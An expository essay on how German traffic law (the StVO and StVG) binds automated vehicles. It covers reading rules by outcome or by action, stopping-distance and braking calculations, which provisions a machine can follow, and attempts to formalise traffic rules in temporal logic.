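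The lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, in Kischel and Rodi's *Driving without a Driver* (2023), sees a similar problem with courts. The traditional standard of care leaves judges a great deal of freedom, and in new areas of technology they probably lack the knowledge to work out what it requires. He would prefer requirements graded by risk, such as stricter ones for heavier or faster vehicles, because parliaments would then decide how much safety the law demands. On this argument, the remedy for private lawmaking is more detailed law, which neither reading provides.

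### The case against

Much of the code is written for a driver who can look in only one direction at a time. Before turning, a driver must pay attention to the traffic behind twice, once before moving into position and again before the turn (§ 9(1)). The sensors on an automated vehicle can monitor all directions continuously, so asking whether it has looked twice seems pointless.

This difference often has little practical effect. A system that monitors the rear all the time also monitors it at the two moments the rule specifies, so it complies on either reading. The helper in the yard is a more difficult case, because using one adds cost and delay without necessarily adding safety. But § 9(5) requires a helper only "if necessary", and one isn't necessary if the sensors cover the whole area, so a reader who focuses on the prescribed action will reach the same answer in many cases. If the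 sensors have a blind spot close to the bumper, both readings require help or a different manoeuvre.

Machines can also be worse than people at perceiving what matters. A driver notices that a pedestrian has seen the car, or that a man on the kerb is waiting for a taxi, not to cross. Software may miss both. Under the outcome-oriented reading, this weakness does not excuse the developer, because a vehicle that cannot perceive what it needs to will not reliably achieve the result the rule protects. It may have to drive more slowly than a person would.

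Critics also object that some rules exist only because people are slow, tired or distracted, and that a machine without these weaknesses has no reason to follow them. § 20(4) allows drivers to pass a bus only at walking pace if it is standing at a stop with its hazard lights on. A machine reacts much sooner, so it could pass at a somewhat higher speed and still stop within the same distance. But the rule also protects passengers who may run into the road without looking, and automation doesn't change how they behave. Before developers discount a rule because it compensates for human weakness, they have to check whether it addresses the weaknesses of drivers or those of other road users.

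The objection engineers take most seriously is that an action-oriented reading would lose safety gains. No one seems to propose the crudest version, which would require the machine to delay braking by the second a driver would need, and the StVO does not require this delay. Most of its rules set a minimum of care, and a vehicle that brakes earlier than a driver could exceeds that minimum. The gain is at risk only where a rule prescribes a particular way of doing something and a machine could use a better one.

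Engineers have also drawn on ethics to support an outcome-oriented approach. In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren: Technische, rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Aspekte*, a 2015 volume edited by Markus Maurer and colleagues, they favour strict rules for dilemmas and a more outcome-based approach to ordinary driving. They also consider it reasonable to value human life above adherence to the traffic code. This may be a good argument about how to design a vehicle, but it doesn't show that any particular provision of the StVO prescribes a result.

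The outcome-oriented reading is also difficult to apply, because it is often unclear which result a rule protects. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, describe the main goal of the StVO as the safety and ease of traffic flow, and note that these two conflict. For example, a vehicle that crawls past every parked car is very safe but of little use. An outcome-oriented developer therefore has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other, whereas a rule that prescribes an action often already includes that decision, if only roughly.

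Neither reading suits the whole StVO, but the wording of each provision usually indicates which to prefer. If a provision requires a result, such as ruling out danger while reversing, an automated vehicle can reasonably achieve it differently from a human driver. If it prescribes conduct that other people rely on as a signal, such as slowing down before a crossing, the vehicle should behave recognisably like a careful driver. Numerical requirements apply as written. This approach follows the ordinary method of interpretation and makes each decision easier to justify later.

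### An illustration: stopping within the visible stretch

§ 3(1) requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see (*innerhalb der übersehbaren Strecke*). It does not specify a reaction time. The following figures are illustrative and assume a dry road, full braking at 8 m/s² from the moment the brakes engage, and a reaction time of 1 second for a human and 0.3 seconds for a machine.

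The stopping distance is the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance, or *vt + v²/2a*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a human driver travels 13.9 metres before braking and 12.1 metres while braking, about 26 metres in all. The machine travels 4.2 metres before braking and stops after about 16. By the same formula, the machine could travel at about 65 km/h and still stop within 26 metres.

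If a bend on a country road with a limit of 100 km/h leaves 26 metres visible, a human may drive at 50 km/h at most. The question is whether an automated vehicle may drive at 65 km/h.

An action-oriented reader would not allow 65 km/h if the rule refers to the speed at which a careful driver would take the bend. But the wording states a result, that the vehicle can stop in time, and the same paragraph makes speed depend on the driver's abilities and the vehicle's characteristics. Read by itself, the sight rule therefore probably permits 65 km/h.

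But the automated vehicle must also comply with the rest of the traffic code, where the calculation looks less favourable. The table shows how fast each vehicle is still going when it reaches an obstacle that appears 20 or 10 metres ahead.

| Vehicle | Stopping distance | Obstacle at 20 m | Obstacle at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver at 50 km/h | 26 m | hits it at 35 km/h | hits it at 50 km/h |
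| Machine at 50 km/h | 16 m | stops in time | hits it at 36 km/h |
| Machine at 65 km/h | 26 m | hits it at 35 km/h | hits it at 57 km/h |

When an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, the faster machine does as well as the human, because two vehicles with the same stopping distance and the same brakes reach an obstacle at the same speed if both have begun to brake. The machine's whole advantage in reaction time has gone into driving faster, so it is no safer here. At 10 metres it does worse, because it starts from a higher speed and has too little road to slow to the human's speed. The same is true of any obstacle that appears less than about 14 metres ahead. To do at least as well as the human at every distance, the machine must not drive faster than 50 km/h.

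The sight rule mainly concerns what may already be on the road beyond the visible stretch, such as a fallen branch or a stationary car. Courts do not usually apply it to someone who suddenly steps out from the side, but other duties cover that person, including the duty to adapt speed to the conditions and the general duty in § 1(2) not to harm or endanger others. A developer who relied on the sight rule alone could build a vehicle that satisfies one sentence of § 3(1) and breaches another. The case for going faster than 50 km/h is better where the road is clear on both sides and nobody can step out, but poor beside a hedge or a row of parked cars.

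In a town the question hardly arises, because the general limit of 50 km/h applies there even under the most favourable circumstances (§ 3(3)).

The other uncertain expression is the "visible" stretch. Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, supplies its own light and can detect a person at night well beyond the range of dipped headlights. The German word, *übersehbar*, describes a stretch that someone can survey, and the drafters were certainly thinking of human sight. But the rule is meant to stop anyone from driving into a space without knowing whether it is clear, and a reliable sensor can provide that knowledge as well as an eye can. On an outcome-oriented reading, "visible" can therefore include what lidar detects.

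The surveyable stretch can't simply be the range on the sensor's data sheet, because the vehicle has to detect everything it might need to stop for. A lidar that detects a lorry at 200 metres may detect a dark tyre lying on the road only at 60. The surveyable stretch is then 60 metres, even on a bright morning when a human can see for half a kilometre. A developer who uses this reading to let the vehicle drive faster than a human at night therefore has to accept that it may also require the vehicle to drive more slowly by day.

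The preceding sentence of § 3(1), by contrast, sets a fixed cap. If fog, snowfall or rain reduces visibility to less than 50 metres, nobody may drive faster than 50 km/h, and the conditions may require a lower speed. The cap applies even to a vehicle whose radar penetrates the fog, although it might be able to stop safely from a much higher speed.

"Visibility" (*Sichtweite*) here is a condition of the road at that moment, not an ability of the individual vehicle, because the sentence names three kinds of weather and attaches a fixed speed to them. It is therefore unconvincing to read the word as meaning what the sensors detect, so that the cap would never apply to a vehicle with good radar. The cap can also be stricter than the stopping-distance calculation for people. With 49 metres of visibility on a dry road, the human in the example could stop in time from about 76 km/h but still may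 not exceed 50. The drafters set this lower limit for everyone, perhaps because drivers misjudge distances in fog or because other people cannot see the vehicle coming, which radar on that vehicle does not change.

The placement of the two sentences side by side provides an argument from the structure of the code. The drafters wrote a number when they wanted a speed that does not depend on ability, and described a result when they wanted one that does.

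### How good a driver the machine must match

Even if a machine does not have to copy a human driver's movements, its developer needs to know how well it must perform. The law offers several hypothetical drivers to compare it with. One has to ask whether each sets a minimum standard that the machine must meet or a maximum that it need not, or may not, exceed.

The most demanding standard is the ideal driver (*Idealfahrer*) of § 17 StVG. When vehicles collide, their keepers usually share the loss according to how far each side caused it. Under § 17(3), a keeper does not have to share the loss if the accident was unavoidable, which requires the keeper and the driver to have taken every care the circumstances demanded. The ideal driver does more than follow the rules. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1992 that someone who exceeds the recommended motorway speed of 130 km/h cannot normally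 rely on this defence, although the recommendation is not binding.

Suppose an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of an automated vehicle travelling at 50 km/h in town. A human driver who needs 26 metres to stop would hit it. The machine in the example would stop after 16 metres, but this vehicle has slower software, needs 25 metres and also hits it. If the ideal driver is a person, the accident may have been unavoidable. But § 17(3) refers to the care the circumstances demand and does not mention human limits, so a court could also ask what a good machine would have done. The defence of unavoidability is also unavailable if a fault in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment caused the accident, and slow software might count as such a fault. A keeper who wants to pay nothing must therefore meet at least the high standard of the ideal driver, which may rise as the technology improves. That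 standard does not limit how much care can be required, and it does not decide whether the vehicle may be on the road.

§ 18 StVG applies a less demanding standard, that of the prudent driver (*besonnener Fahrer*). The driver is liable alongside the keeper unless the driver can show ordinary care and therefore no fault. Stender-Vorwachs and Steege, in a 2017 article on autonomous driving, give the common definition of the driver of a conventional car as the person steering it at the moment of the accident. At Level 3 the StVG treats the user as the driver, so her liability under § 18 depends on whether she used the system and took over as a prudent person would. An autonomous vehicle has no driver whose prudence a court could examine. In both cases, § 18 does not directly regulate how well the software has to drive.

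An action-oriented reader would probably use the prudent driver as a minimum standard for the machine. Steege sees limits to transferring the human standard of care to automated vehicles. A prudent driver knows, among other things, when they are tired or upset, and this has no close counterpart in software. An injured person may also expect more of a machine than of a driver. Salem and colleagues explain that under product liability law, a design is defective if an average user cannot use the vehicle safely for its intended purpose, and that courts consider justified safety expectations. If people come to expect machines to react in 0.3 seconds, a vehicle that only matches a prudent driver may not meet that expectation.

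Approval law compares the vehicle as a whole with a human driver. According to Nolte and colleagues, UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on Level 4 both define an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This sets a minimum standard, and the UN regulation also acknowledges that an automated system can prevent some, but not all, of the collisions that a competent human could not. Neither text defines risk. Nolte and colleagues note that the UN regulation's comparison could be based on accidents, rule violations or changes in traffic flow, and a vehicle might pass on one measure and fail on another.

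In July 2026, UN members agreed on approval rules for autonomous cars. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* summarised the standard as at least as safe as a human, which makes it a minimum, and described the demands on driving skill as modest. How strict the standard is depends a good deal on which human is meant, since a competent and careful driver is better than the average one, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

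German law is less consistent. Nolte and colleagues found two different comparisons with human drivers in the ordinance on autonomous vehicles as it stood before its amendment in May 2026. An operating area could be approved only if the vehicle did not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, which amounts to being as good as human drivers. The test cases, however, had to be suitable to show that the vehicle was safer than human-driven ones. Other provisions required that it not endanger life and limb at all, which no vehicle can guarantee. All of these are minimum requirements, but some are stricter than others. The vehicle's SAE level does not help to choose between them because, as Hilgendorf notes, no binding standard of conduct follows from it.

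A vehicle may not break a traffic rule under any of these comparisons just because it is safer than a human driver. The UN and EU regulations and the StVG require compliance with traffic rules as a separate condition, so an automated vehicle must keep to the 50 km/h limit in fog even if it would be safe at 70.

On the bend with 26 metres of visible road, the machine driving at 65 km/h does as well as the careful human when the obstacle is at least 14 metres away and worse when it is closer. It would therefore have trouble meeting even the "as good as" standard on a road where people can step out. It cannot meet a "better than" standard at that speed, because it does not do better than the human at any distance. To be safer than the driver it replaces, it has to give up some of the extra speed that its faster reactions would allow.

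## Checking which provisions a machine can follow

A rule can bind an automated vehicle and have a clear meaning but still be impossible to program. For example, § 36 StVO clearly requires drivers to follow a police officer's directions, but an officer may tell a driver to reverse twenty metres and leave by a farm track, and no developer can list every such instruction in advance. A manufacturer therefore has to check the traffic rules one at a time before declaring that its vehicle can comply with them. A provision is executable if its wording is precise enough, and the relevant facts detectable enough, for a machine to follow it as the law stands.

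### How to audit a provision

The audit has to specify the date for which it checks the code, because the code keeps changing. The annotated StVO that Heinrich Vogel publishes for driving instructors and lawyers omits the changes made by an ordinance of 30 January 2026, because they take effect only on 1 March 2027. A vehicle that goes into service this winter will drive under both versions, so its developer has to audit both wherever they differ.

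The auditor then separates when a provision applies from what it requires. § 5(4), for instance, applies when a motor vehicle overtakes a cyclist and requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere. Each term needs a definition. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022) uses the method of a German legal opinion for this. It starts with a question about the driver's duties in a particular traffic scene, defines the provision's terms, and then applies them to the scene. The paper's example is a pedestrian crossing. It takes the features by which a vehicle can recognise one from the administrative regulation on the StVO, which tells authorities how to apply the code. Salem and colleagues recommend monographs, papers and article-by-article commentaries as further sources.

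The administrative regulation binds authorities but not courts, and a commentary binds nobody, though a judge will probably consult it. The regulation also describes how a crossing should look, so a vehicle that knows only those features might miss a crossing whose paint has worn off.

The auditor next decides whether the demand is absolute or relative. An absolute demand is a number or a yes or no, like the 1.5 metres. A relative demand depends on the circumstances and requires some judgement, like the "moderate speed" at which drivers have to approach a level crossing (§ 19(1)). The auditor then lists the facts the vehicle must detect, and from how far away and how reliably it must detect them.

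Absolute demands are often no easier for a machine to follow than relative ones. To keep 1.5 metres from a cyclist, the vehicle has to recognise the cyclist, know whether it is in a built-up area and measure the gap. § 5(4) does not specify the points to measure between. The cautious choice is from the car's mirror to the outermost part of the cyclist or the bicycle, and if the sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the vehicle has to aim for at least 1.6 metres. The duty to be able to stop within the visible stretch of road is relative, but a computer can calculate many times a second whether the vehicle meets it.

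The audit ends with one of three verdicts: the provision is executable as it stands, executable after a choice, or not yet executable. "Executable after a choice" means that the law leaves a number or category open, and the developer can program the rule once she has filled it in.

Whether a machine can follow a provision matters a lot because, on the wide reading of § 1a(2) no. 2 StVG, a vehicle may not drive itself where a rule it cannot follow might apply. Some lawyers argued in 2017 that the clause covers only the rules a system can recognise within its limits. They reasoned that automated systems cannot comply with every rule, so on any other reading the statute would apply to nothing. They described the technology of the time fairly, but on their reading a system with less equipment has fewer rules to follow, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule on sirens by leaving out the microphone.

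### Where the wording gets in the way

Earlier attempts to restate traffic rules for computers typically covered only a few of them. In *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations*, Schmid, Schallau and colleagues (2025) examined the StVO comprehensively, concentrating on the rules relevant to passenger cars. They used inductive coding, a method common in the social sciences in which researchers label passages as they read and draw their categories from the text rather than fixing them in advance. They sorted the legal concepts, separated the rules that apply to an automated driving system from the rest, and looked for recurring sentence structures. The team came from the Technical University of Dortmund, Volkswagen and a Fraunhofer institute for software.

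Many sentences in the StVO have the form "whoever wants to do X must first do Y". For example, whoever wants to turn must signal in good time (§ 9(1)). A developer who has found a sound way to translate one such sentence can reuse most of it for the others.

Schmid and colleagues describe vague wording, implicit assumptions and missing quantification as structural obstacles to formalizing the rules and to verifying that a system follows them. They want future legislation to be better suited to automated interpretation and monitoring. An auditor working with the present text needs to know which of these defects a provision has, because each calls for a different remedy.

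A missing number is the easiest defect to repair. § 5(2) allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher speed" than the vehicle being overtaken but gives no figure. In 2008, the higher regional court in Hamm held that a lorry overtaking on a motorway should take no longer than about 45 seconds, which works out at a speed difference of roughly 10 km/h. Where no court has supplied a figure, the developer can choose one and defend it.

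Setting a numerical value does not help a machine interpret a word like "consideration". Steege similarly distinguishes undefined legal terms that can be quantified from those that remain open to evaluation. Walking speed is of the first kind, and a compelling reason to brake is mostly of the second.

Implicit assumptions are easier to overlook because the wording looks clear. At a level crossing, road users must wait if they hear a signal such as the whistle of an approaching train (§ 19(2)). The drafters assumed that drivers can hear. A vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar but no microphone cannot follow this part of the rule, and an auditor who thinks of sensors as a substitute for eyes may not notice.

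§ 20 protects the passengers of scheduled buses and marked school buses at stops, which assumes that drivers can tell these buses from a tourist coach that has pulled in. The vehicle can avoid the problem by treating every bus at a stop as a scheduled one, though it will then pass a few coaches more slowly than it needs to.

Developers can avoid many awkward distinctions like this by always obeying the stricter rule. This fails when the more cautious behaviour is itself a violation. For example, braking hard whenever in doubt is cautious towards what is in front of the vehicle, but it violates § 4(1).

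### Braking hard, and for what

Steege tests whether automated vehicles can follow the rules of the StVO by examining the ban on hard braking term by term. He classes "driving ahead" as a descriptive term because it refers to something observable. A rear-facing sensor can establish whether anyone is behind. If nobody is, the ban does not apply, and the vehicle may brake hard for a hedgehog.

"Hard" (*stark*) is more troublesome. Steege treats it as a prime example of legal uncertainty and asks whether sudden braking counts as hard braking. The first sentence of § 4(1) requires drivers to allow for the vehicle ahead braking suddenly (*plötzlich*), and the next sentence forbids braking hard. Different words in consecutive sentences probably mean different things, so a light, unexpected dab on the brakes would be sudden without being hard.

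The developer might borrow a figure from approval law. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a braking demand of more than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. That threshold was set for another purpose, but the engineers who build Level 3 systems already use it.

The aim of preventing rear-end collisions suggests another approach. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind needs one second to react and can then brake at 8 m/s². She avoids a collision if her gap plus the braking distance of the car in front is at least as long as her own stopping distance of 26 metres. With a gap of one second, or 14 metres, she can stop in time even if the car in front also brakes at 8 m/s². With a gap of 0.8 seconds, she hits the car in front if it brakes at more than about 6.5 m/s². With a gap of half a second, or 7 metres, she hits it if it brakes at more than about 5 m/s².

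So the same braking can be harmless or cause a crash, depending on how close the car behind is. A human driver can at best glance in the mirror, whereas the machine can measure the gap and adjust its threshold. However, *stark* describes the braking, not the gap, and a court might well find that 7 m/s² is hard regardless of what is behind. A cautious developer would set a fixed limit, such as 5 m/s², and lower it when someone is tailgating.

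To apply the term "compelling reason", a vehicle must identify what it is braking for. Steege sorts the possible reasons into people, property and animals, and divides the animals into small and larger ones. People cause the least difficulty, since a person's life outweighs any amount of vehicle damage. But the vehicle must also infer when a person may be nearby. A football rolling into the road is worth perhaps twenty euros, but a child may be running after it, and a vehicle that assesses only the ball will wrongly conclude that it has no compelling reason to brake.

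When property is at stake, the developer can use the comparison of values from the fox judgment. A steel beam that would wreck the car justifies hard braking, but an empty cardboard box does not. A box full of tiles might also justify it, but looks the same as an empty one on camera.

Among animals, the same comparison rules out the fox and probably allows for the wild boar, but it doesn't settle the matter for badgers, dogs and lambs. A developer could draw the line at an estimated size or weight, but any such line would be somewhat arbitrary.

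Other legal systems draw the line elsewhere. The Swiss rule forbids sudden stops only when they are unnecessary. *BGE 115 IV 248* (1989), a decision of the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland, concerned a woman who was prosecuted after an incident while driving at about 60 km/h. The court held that animals suddenly appearing on the road create a dangerous situation in which even abrupt braking is not unnecessary. It added that drivers do not, in principle, have to expect the person behind them to be inattentive. The comparison with the German fox is not exact, because that fox never stepped onto the road. Still, a vehicle crossing from Germany into Switzerland may need a different braking setting for foxes.

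Human drivers usually know, or say they know, what they braked for. In the fox case the court had to rely on recollections, and the AG Pfaffenhofen held that a judge may believe a party's own account over that of a witness. An automated vehicle may have a record showing that it classified the object as a fox with 70 per cent confidence and as a small child with 2 per cent. The court would then have evidence of uncertainty in the classification, and would have to decide whether that uncertainty can be a compelling reason to brake.

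Steege examines this problem together with late recognition, which is the simpler of the two. If the vehicle should have detected the child earlier, it still has to brake, but its mistake was driving too fast for its sensors, and it may be held responsible for the rear-end collision for that reason.

When a vehicle brakes hard because it is unsure what is ahead, whether it broke the rule depends largely on whether the court considers what was actually on the road or what reasonably appeared to be there at the time. Under the first test, every emergency stop for a plastic bag is a violation. Under the second, doubt can justify braking, but a vehicle with a worse camera could then justify more stops. It would make more sense to ask what a competent system should have recognised, though no German court seems to have had to decide this yet.

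The two viewpoints can diverge widely, as some invented figures show. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a rear-end collision, and one emergency stop in ten causes such a collision. Braking is then the better choice if the probability that the object is a person exceeds 0.1 × 1/100, or 0.1 per cent. If the vehicle estimates that probability at 0.2 per cent, it should brake, though if its estimates are accurate, no person will be there in 499 of 500 such cases. Giving a life more weight, as lawyers who dislike this comparison might, only lowers the threshold. A policy that is right on average thus produces many stops that look like violations when judged individually.

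Steege also considers whether the availability of a milder response limits what counts as a compelling reason, which is the most useful idea in the discussion for engineers. Moderate braking does not count as hard braking, so it needs no compelling reason. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second slows a vehicle from 50 to 39 km/h, alerts the driver behind through the brake lights and gives the sensors another second to identify a detected object. Full braking is then necessary only if the object turns out to be a child, or if it appeared too close for the vehicle to brake moderately first.

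Developers must still decide which court rulings the vehicle should follow. Steege discusses whether they would have to program the case law into the vehicle and keep that database up to date as rulings change or contradict each other. Even a complete database of rulings would omit the many occasions on which a driver braked hard for a cat and nothing happened, because courts hear about hard braking only after a collision. A machine can follow the rule only after the developer has made several choices, and the developer cannot be sure that a court will accept all of them.

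### Walking speed

A blue sign showing a house, a car and children at play marks the start of a traffic-calmed area, where vehicles must keep to walking speed (*Schrittgeschwindigkeit*). The code does not define that speed. According to the official reasons for the sign, it is very slow, the speed of a pedestrian walking normally, and in any case well below 20 km/h.

Courts have set different numbers. In its reasons for closing a petition, the Deutscher Bundestag explained that the higher regional court in Cologne put the speed at 4 to 7 km/h and that other courts set the limit at 10 km/h. Courts in Düsseldorf and Brandenburg have also settled on about 7 km/h, while the higher regional court in Hamm and the local court in Leipzig have accepted speeds between 10 and 15 km/h. The Bundestag still defended the open wording, on the usual ground that rigid requirements often don't fit every conceivable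 situation.

That is a good argument for leaving "compelling reason" open but a weaker one for "walking speed", because it is hard to think of a situation in a residential street that calls for 13 km/h. The spread is also less of a problem for automated vehicles than for human drivers. Human drivers can plead that a speedometer is hard to read at such speeds and that the car keeps creeping forward, but an automated vehicle can hold exactly 7 km/h, which satisfies every court mentioned here. Driving 100 metres at that speed takes about 51 seconds, only 15 more than at 10 km/h.

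But in the emergency corridor rule (§ 11(2)), walking speed triggers a duty rather than setting a limit, so the cautious choice is the highest figure. A vehicle that waits until the queue has slowed to 7 km/h will be late if a court considers 10 or 15 km/h to be walking speed. A developer who uses one value throughout the software will therefore get one of the two rules wrong. Using a low value for the residential street and a high one for the motorway is hard to justify linguistically, but it keeps the vehicle within the law on either reading.

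### Police officers, sirens and a wave of the hand

The provisions discussed so far only require the vehicle to observe and measure. Others depend on one person giving another an order, a warning or an offer to let them go first.

Police directions take precedence over traffic lights, signs and all other rules, though they do not release anyone from the duty to take care (§ 36(1)). The code defines a few arm signals for junctions, which a developer can program. An arm stretched out across the direction of travel means stop, and a raised arm means wait for the next signal, or clear the junction if you are already in it. But the order to stop remains in force after the officer lowers the arm, as long as the officer keeps the same stance. A vehicle that arrives ten seconds later therefore has to stop for a person standing in the road with lowered arms, even though the light is green. It must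 also distinguish an officer from a building worker in a similar jacket, whose waving does not have the same authority.

Individual instructions are harder, since an officer can order practically anything. In his 2022 thesis, Steege counted police signs and instructions among the matters that might be formalised, and discussed the problems of implementation. Recognition has since become less of an obstacle because current AI models can interpret many gestures and spoken sentences. But the developer still cannot specify in advance how the vehicle will respond to an open-ended set of orders, so she can hardly test whether it responds correctly. In an autonomous vehicle, the technical supervisor may be able to help by approving a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, but the vehicle must first understand the order well enough to propose one.

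The duty to make way under § 38(1), which looks easier to follow, arises only when the blue light and the siren are on together. A blue light alone is a warning, for example at the scene of an accident. The vehicle therefore needs to detect both, which a camera alone cannot do. What "make way" requires also depends on the road. It may mean pulling over, driving on to the next gap, or staying put if the ambulance already has a clear lane.

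The ambulance driver also has duties, which complicate matters for the machine. The law exempts her from the ordinary rules, but the further she departs from them, the more care she must take. At a red light, she has to edge into the junction and make sure that all the cross traffic has noticed her signals (Polizei Dein Partner, 2025). She can check this with human drivers by watching whether they brake or look round. A driverless car may have detected the siren from 300 metres away and calculated that it will clear the junction well before she arrives. If it therefore keeps its speed, it will appear not to have detected her, and she will have to stop for it. The car should slow down early, even if it doesn't need to, so that she can tell it has detected her.

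The Bundesregierung rejected the Bundesrat's request to name §§ 36 and 38 in the 2021 bill. It replied that both are traffic rules directed at driving and so did not need to be named.

The reply is useful to an auditor because it removes any doubt that these provisions bind the vehicle. It does not make them easier to follow, and the Bundesrat's amendment would not have either. The Bundesrat expected vehicles to recognise police signs and apply them as the situation requires, and to respond to sirens appropriately in the individual case. These demands are also relative. Neither side discussed how a machine would meet them, or what should happen if it could not. If the government was right, a vehicle that cannot follow an officer's directions fails the requirement in § 1e, even if it rarely meets an officer.

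§ 11(3) contains two rules about giving up priority, which the auditor should treat separately. Anyone who has priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires it. A road user may rely on someone else giving up priority only after reaching an understanding with that person. The standard case is four cars arriving together at a junction without signs. Each must give way to the car on its right, so none may go, and in practice one driver waves another through.

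A machine can follow the condition on relying on others if the developer has the vehicle ignore waving and wait until the other car has visibly stopped or gone. This complies because the condition only restricts a permission, which no one is obliged to use. The approach is safe but may be slow. Two such vehicles facing each other could wait for a long time, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty not to obstruct others more than necessary.

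Giving up its own priority is harder for the vehicle. The phrase "if the traffic situation requires it" gives no test for when to yield, and a vehicle that yields must also make its intention clear to others. Many human drivers do this by flashing their headlights, but § 16 allows flashing only when overtaking outside built-up areas or when someone is in danger. A manufacturer that programmed the vehicle to flash when yielding would therefore be building in a violation. The vehicle can instead stop early and stay stopped, which most people will eventually interpret correctly.

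§ 1 is the most general provision. It requires constant caution and mutual consideration, and it forbids harming or endangering others, or obstructing or annoying them more than the circumstances make unavoidable. The auditor can translate parts of this, because harm is observable and engineers measure danger by quantities such as the time left before two vehicles would collide. They have no such quantity for annoyance. The developer cannot set § 1 aside as a preamble, because it governs the situations for which the code has no specific rule.

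In *Teil-Grund- und Teil-Endurteil v. 22.10.2025* (2025), the Munich higher regional court (OLG München) decided that "right before left" does not apply in a traffic-calmed area, directly or indirectly, because the rule exists for flowing traffic. The court considered an equal split of liability justified where both sides had failed to take enough care. A developer who had programmed the ordinary priority rule for residential streets would have sent the vehicle into such a junction as if it had the right of way, although at 7 km/h it could have stopped within a metre.

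The table sorts the provisions by how far a machine can follow them as the law stands.

| Provision | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General limit of 50 km/h in built-up areas, § 3(3) | Executable | A fixed number; signs and maps show where it applies |
| Gap when overtaking cyclists, § 5(4) | Executable | A fixed number, with a margin for measuring error |
| Hard braking, § 4(1) | After a choice | The developer must set a figure for "hard" and decide which objects justify it; doubtful detections remain a risk |
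| Walking speed, sign 325.1 | After a choice | Courts accept different figures; 7 km/h satisfies all of those cited |
| Blue light and siren, § 38(1) | After a choice | Light and sound are detectable; the developer must decide what making way involves on each type of road |
| Police signs at junctions, § 36(2) | After a choice | The signs are defined; the developer must decide how certain the vehicle has to be that the person is an officer |
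| Relying on another's waiver, § 11(3) | After a choice | The vehicle can refuse to rely on gestures, at the cost of delay |
| Giving up its own priority, § 11(3) | Not yet | No test for when the situation requires it, and no reliable signal for saying so |
| Individual police instructions, § 36(1) | Not yet | Nobody can list or test them in advance |
| Mutual consideration, § 1 | Not yet | Only harm and danger are measurable |

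## Turning a traffic rule into a vehicle specification

Once an auditor has decided that a machine can follow a provision, someone has to write down how the vehicle will do so. Engineers call the result a behaviour specification, which Salem and colleagues define as a consistent set of requirements for the manoeuvres a vehicle may perform under given conditions. Some teams translate a rule straight into a logical formula. Others first analyse the rule as a lawyer would, for one particular traffic scene, record their assumptions, and then formalise the outcome. Both methods produce something a computer can check, but they differ in how easily anyone can later find the legal choices made along the way, such as the figure for "hard" braking that the StVO leaves out.

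### Translating a rule straight into logic

Westhofen and colleagues trace the idea of expressing laws in logic to a 1986 program that did this for the British Nationality Act. Others tried it on traffic rules in 1991, to support lawyers and teaching.

Ordinary logic works with statements that are true or false at one moment, such as "the car is in the left lane". But many traffic rules concern the order of events, like the rule that a driver has to signal before turning. Temporal logic can express this order by adding a few words about time. "Always" means that a statement holds at every moment, "eventually" that it holds at some later moment, and "until" that one statement stays true up to the moment another becomes true. Metric temporal logic adds durations, so a formula can also express "within three seconds" or "at some time in the last three seconds". A program called a monitor can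 then check a recorded journey step by step and report when a formula becomes false.

In 2015 Rizaldi and Althoff restated parts of the Vienna Convention in formal logic to determine from recorded data which vehicle was liable for a collision. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, published two years later by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, addressed the German rules on overtaking. The team included the lawyer Eric Hilgendorf and used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Members of the group had already used a theorem prover to show that their definition of a safe distance was correct.

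A proof of this kind verifies the mathematics but not the choice of what to prove. Rizaldi's team defined overtaking as changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, pointed out that German courts count passing alone as overtaking. Under the narrower definition, a driver who passes on the left and stays in that lane has not overtaken anyone, so the rules on overtaking would not apply to her.

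Esterle and colleagues formalised traffic rules for dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the vehicle must then do), and wrote the exceptions into the premise. They tested six formalised rules on a public dataset of dense traffic, using one merging scene from Germany and one from China. About 1 per cent of vehicles in the German scene broke the zipper rule, which makes drivers merge alternately where a lane ends, against more than 2 per cent in the Chinese scene. In both scenes, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 per cent of the time in the German scene and about 4 per cent in the Chinese one. Two stretches of road are weak evidence about differences between the countries, but the recordings also revealed mistakes in the team's definitions.

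Some choices in these formulas are legal ones. For the speed advantage in overtaking, the team used the courts' figure of 10 km/h for lorries and applied it to cars as well, because it found no figure for them. § 5(4) tells drivers to move back to the right as soon as possible. The team relaxed this to a ban on moving back before there is a safe distance to the vehicle behind. The formula therefore allows a car to stay in the left lane indefinitely, which the code prohibits.

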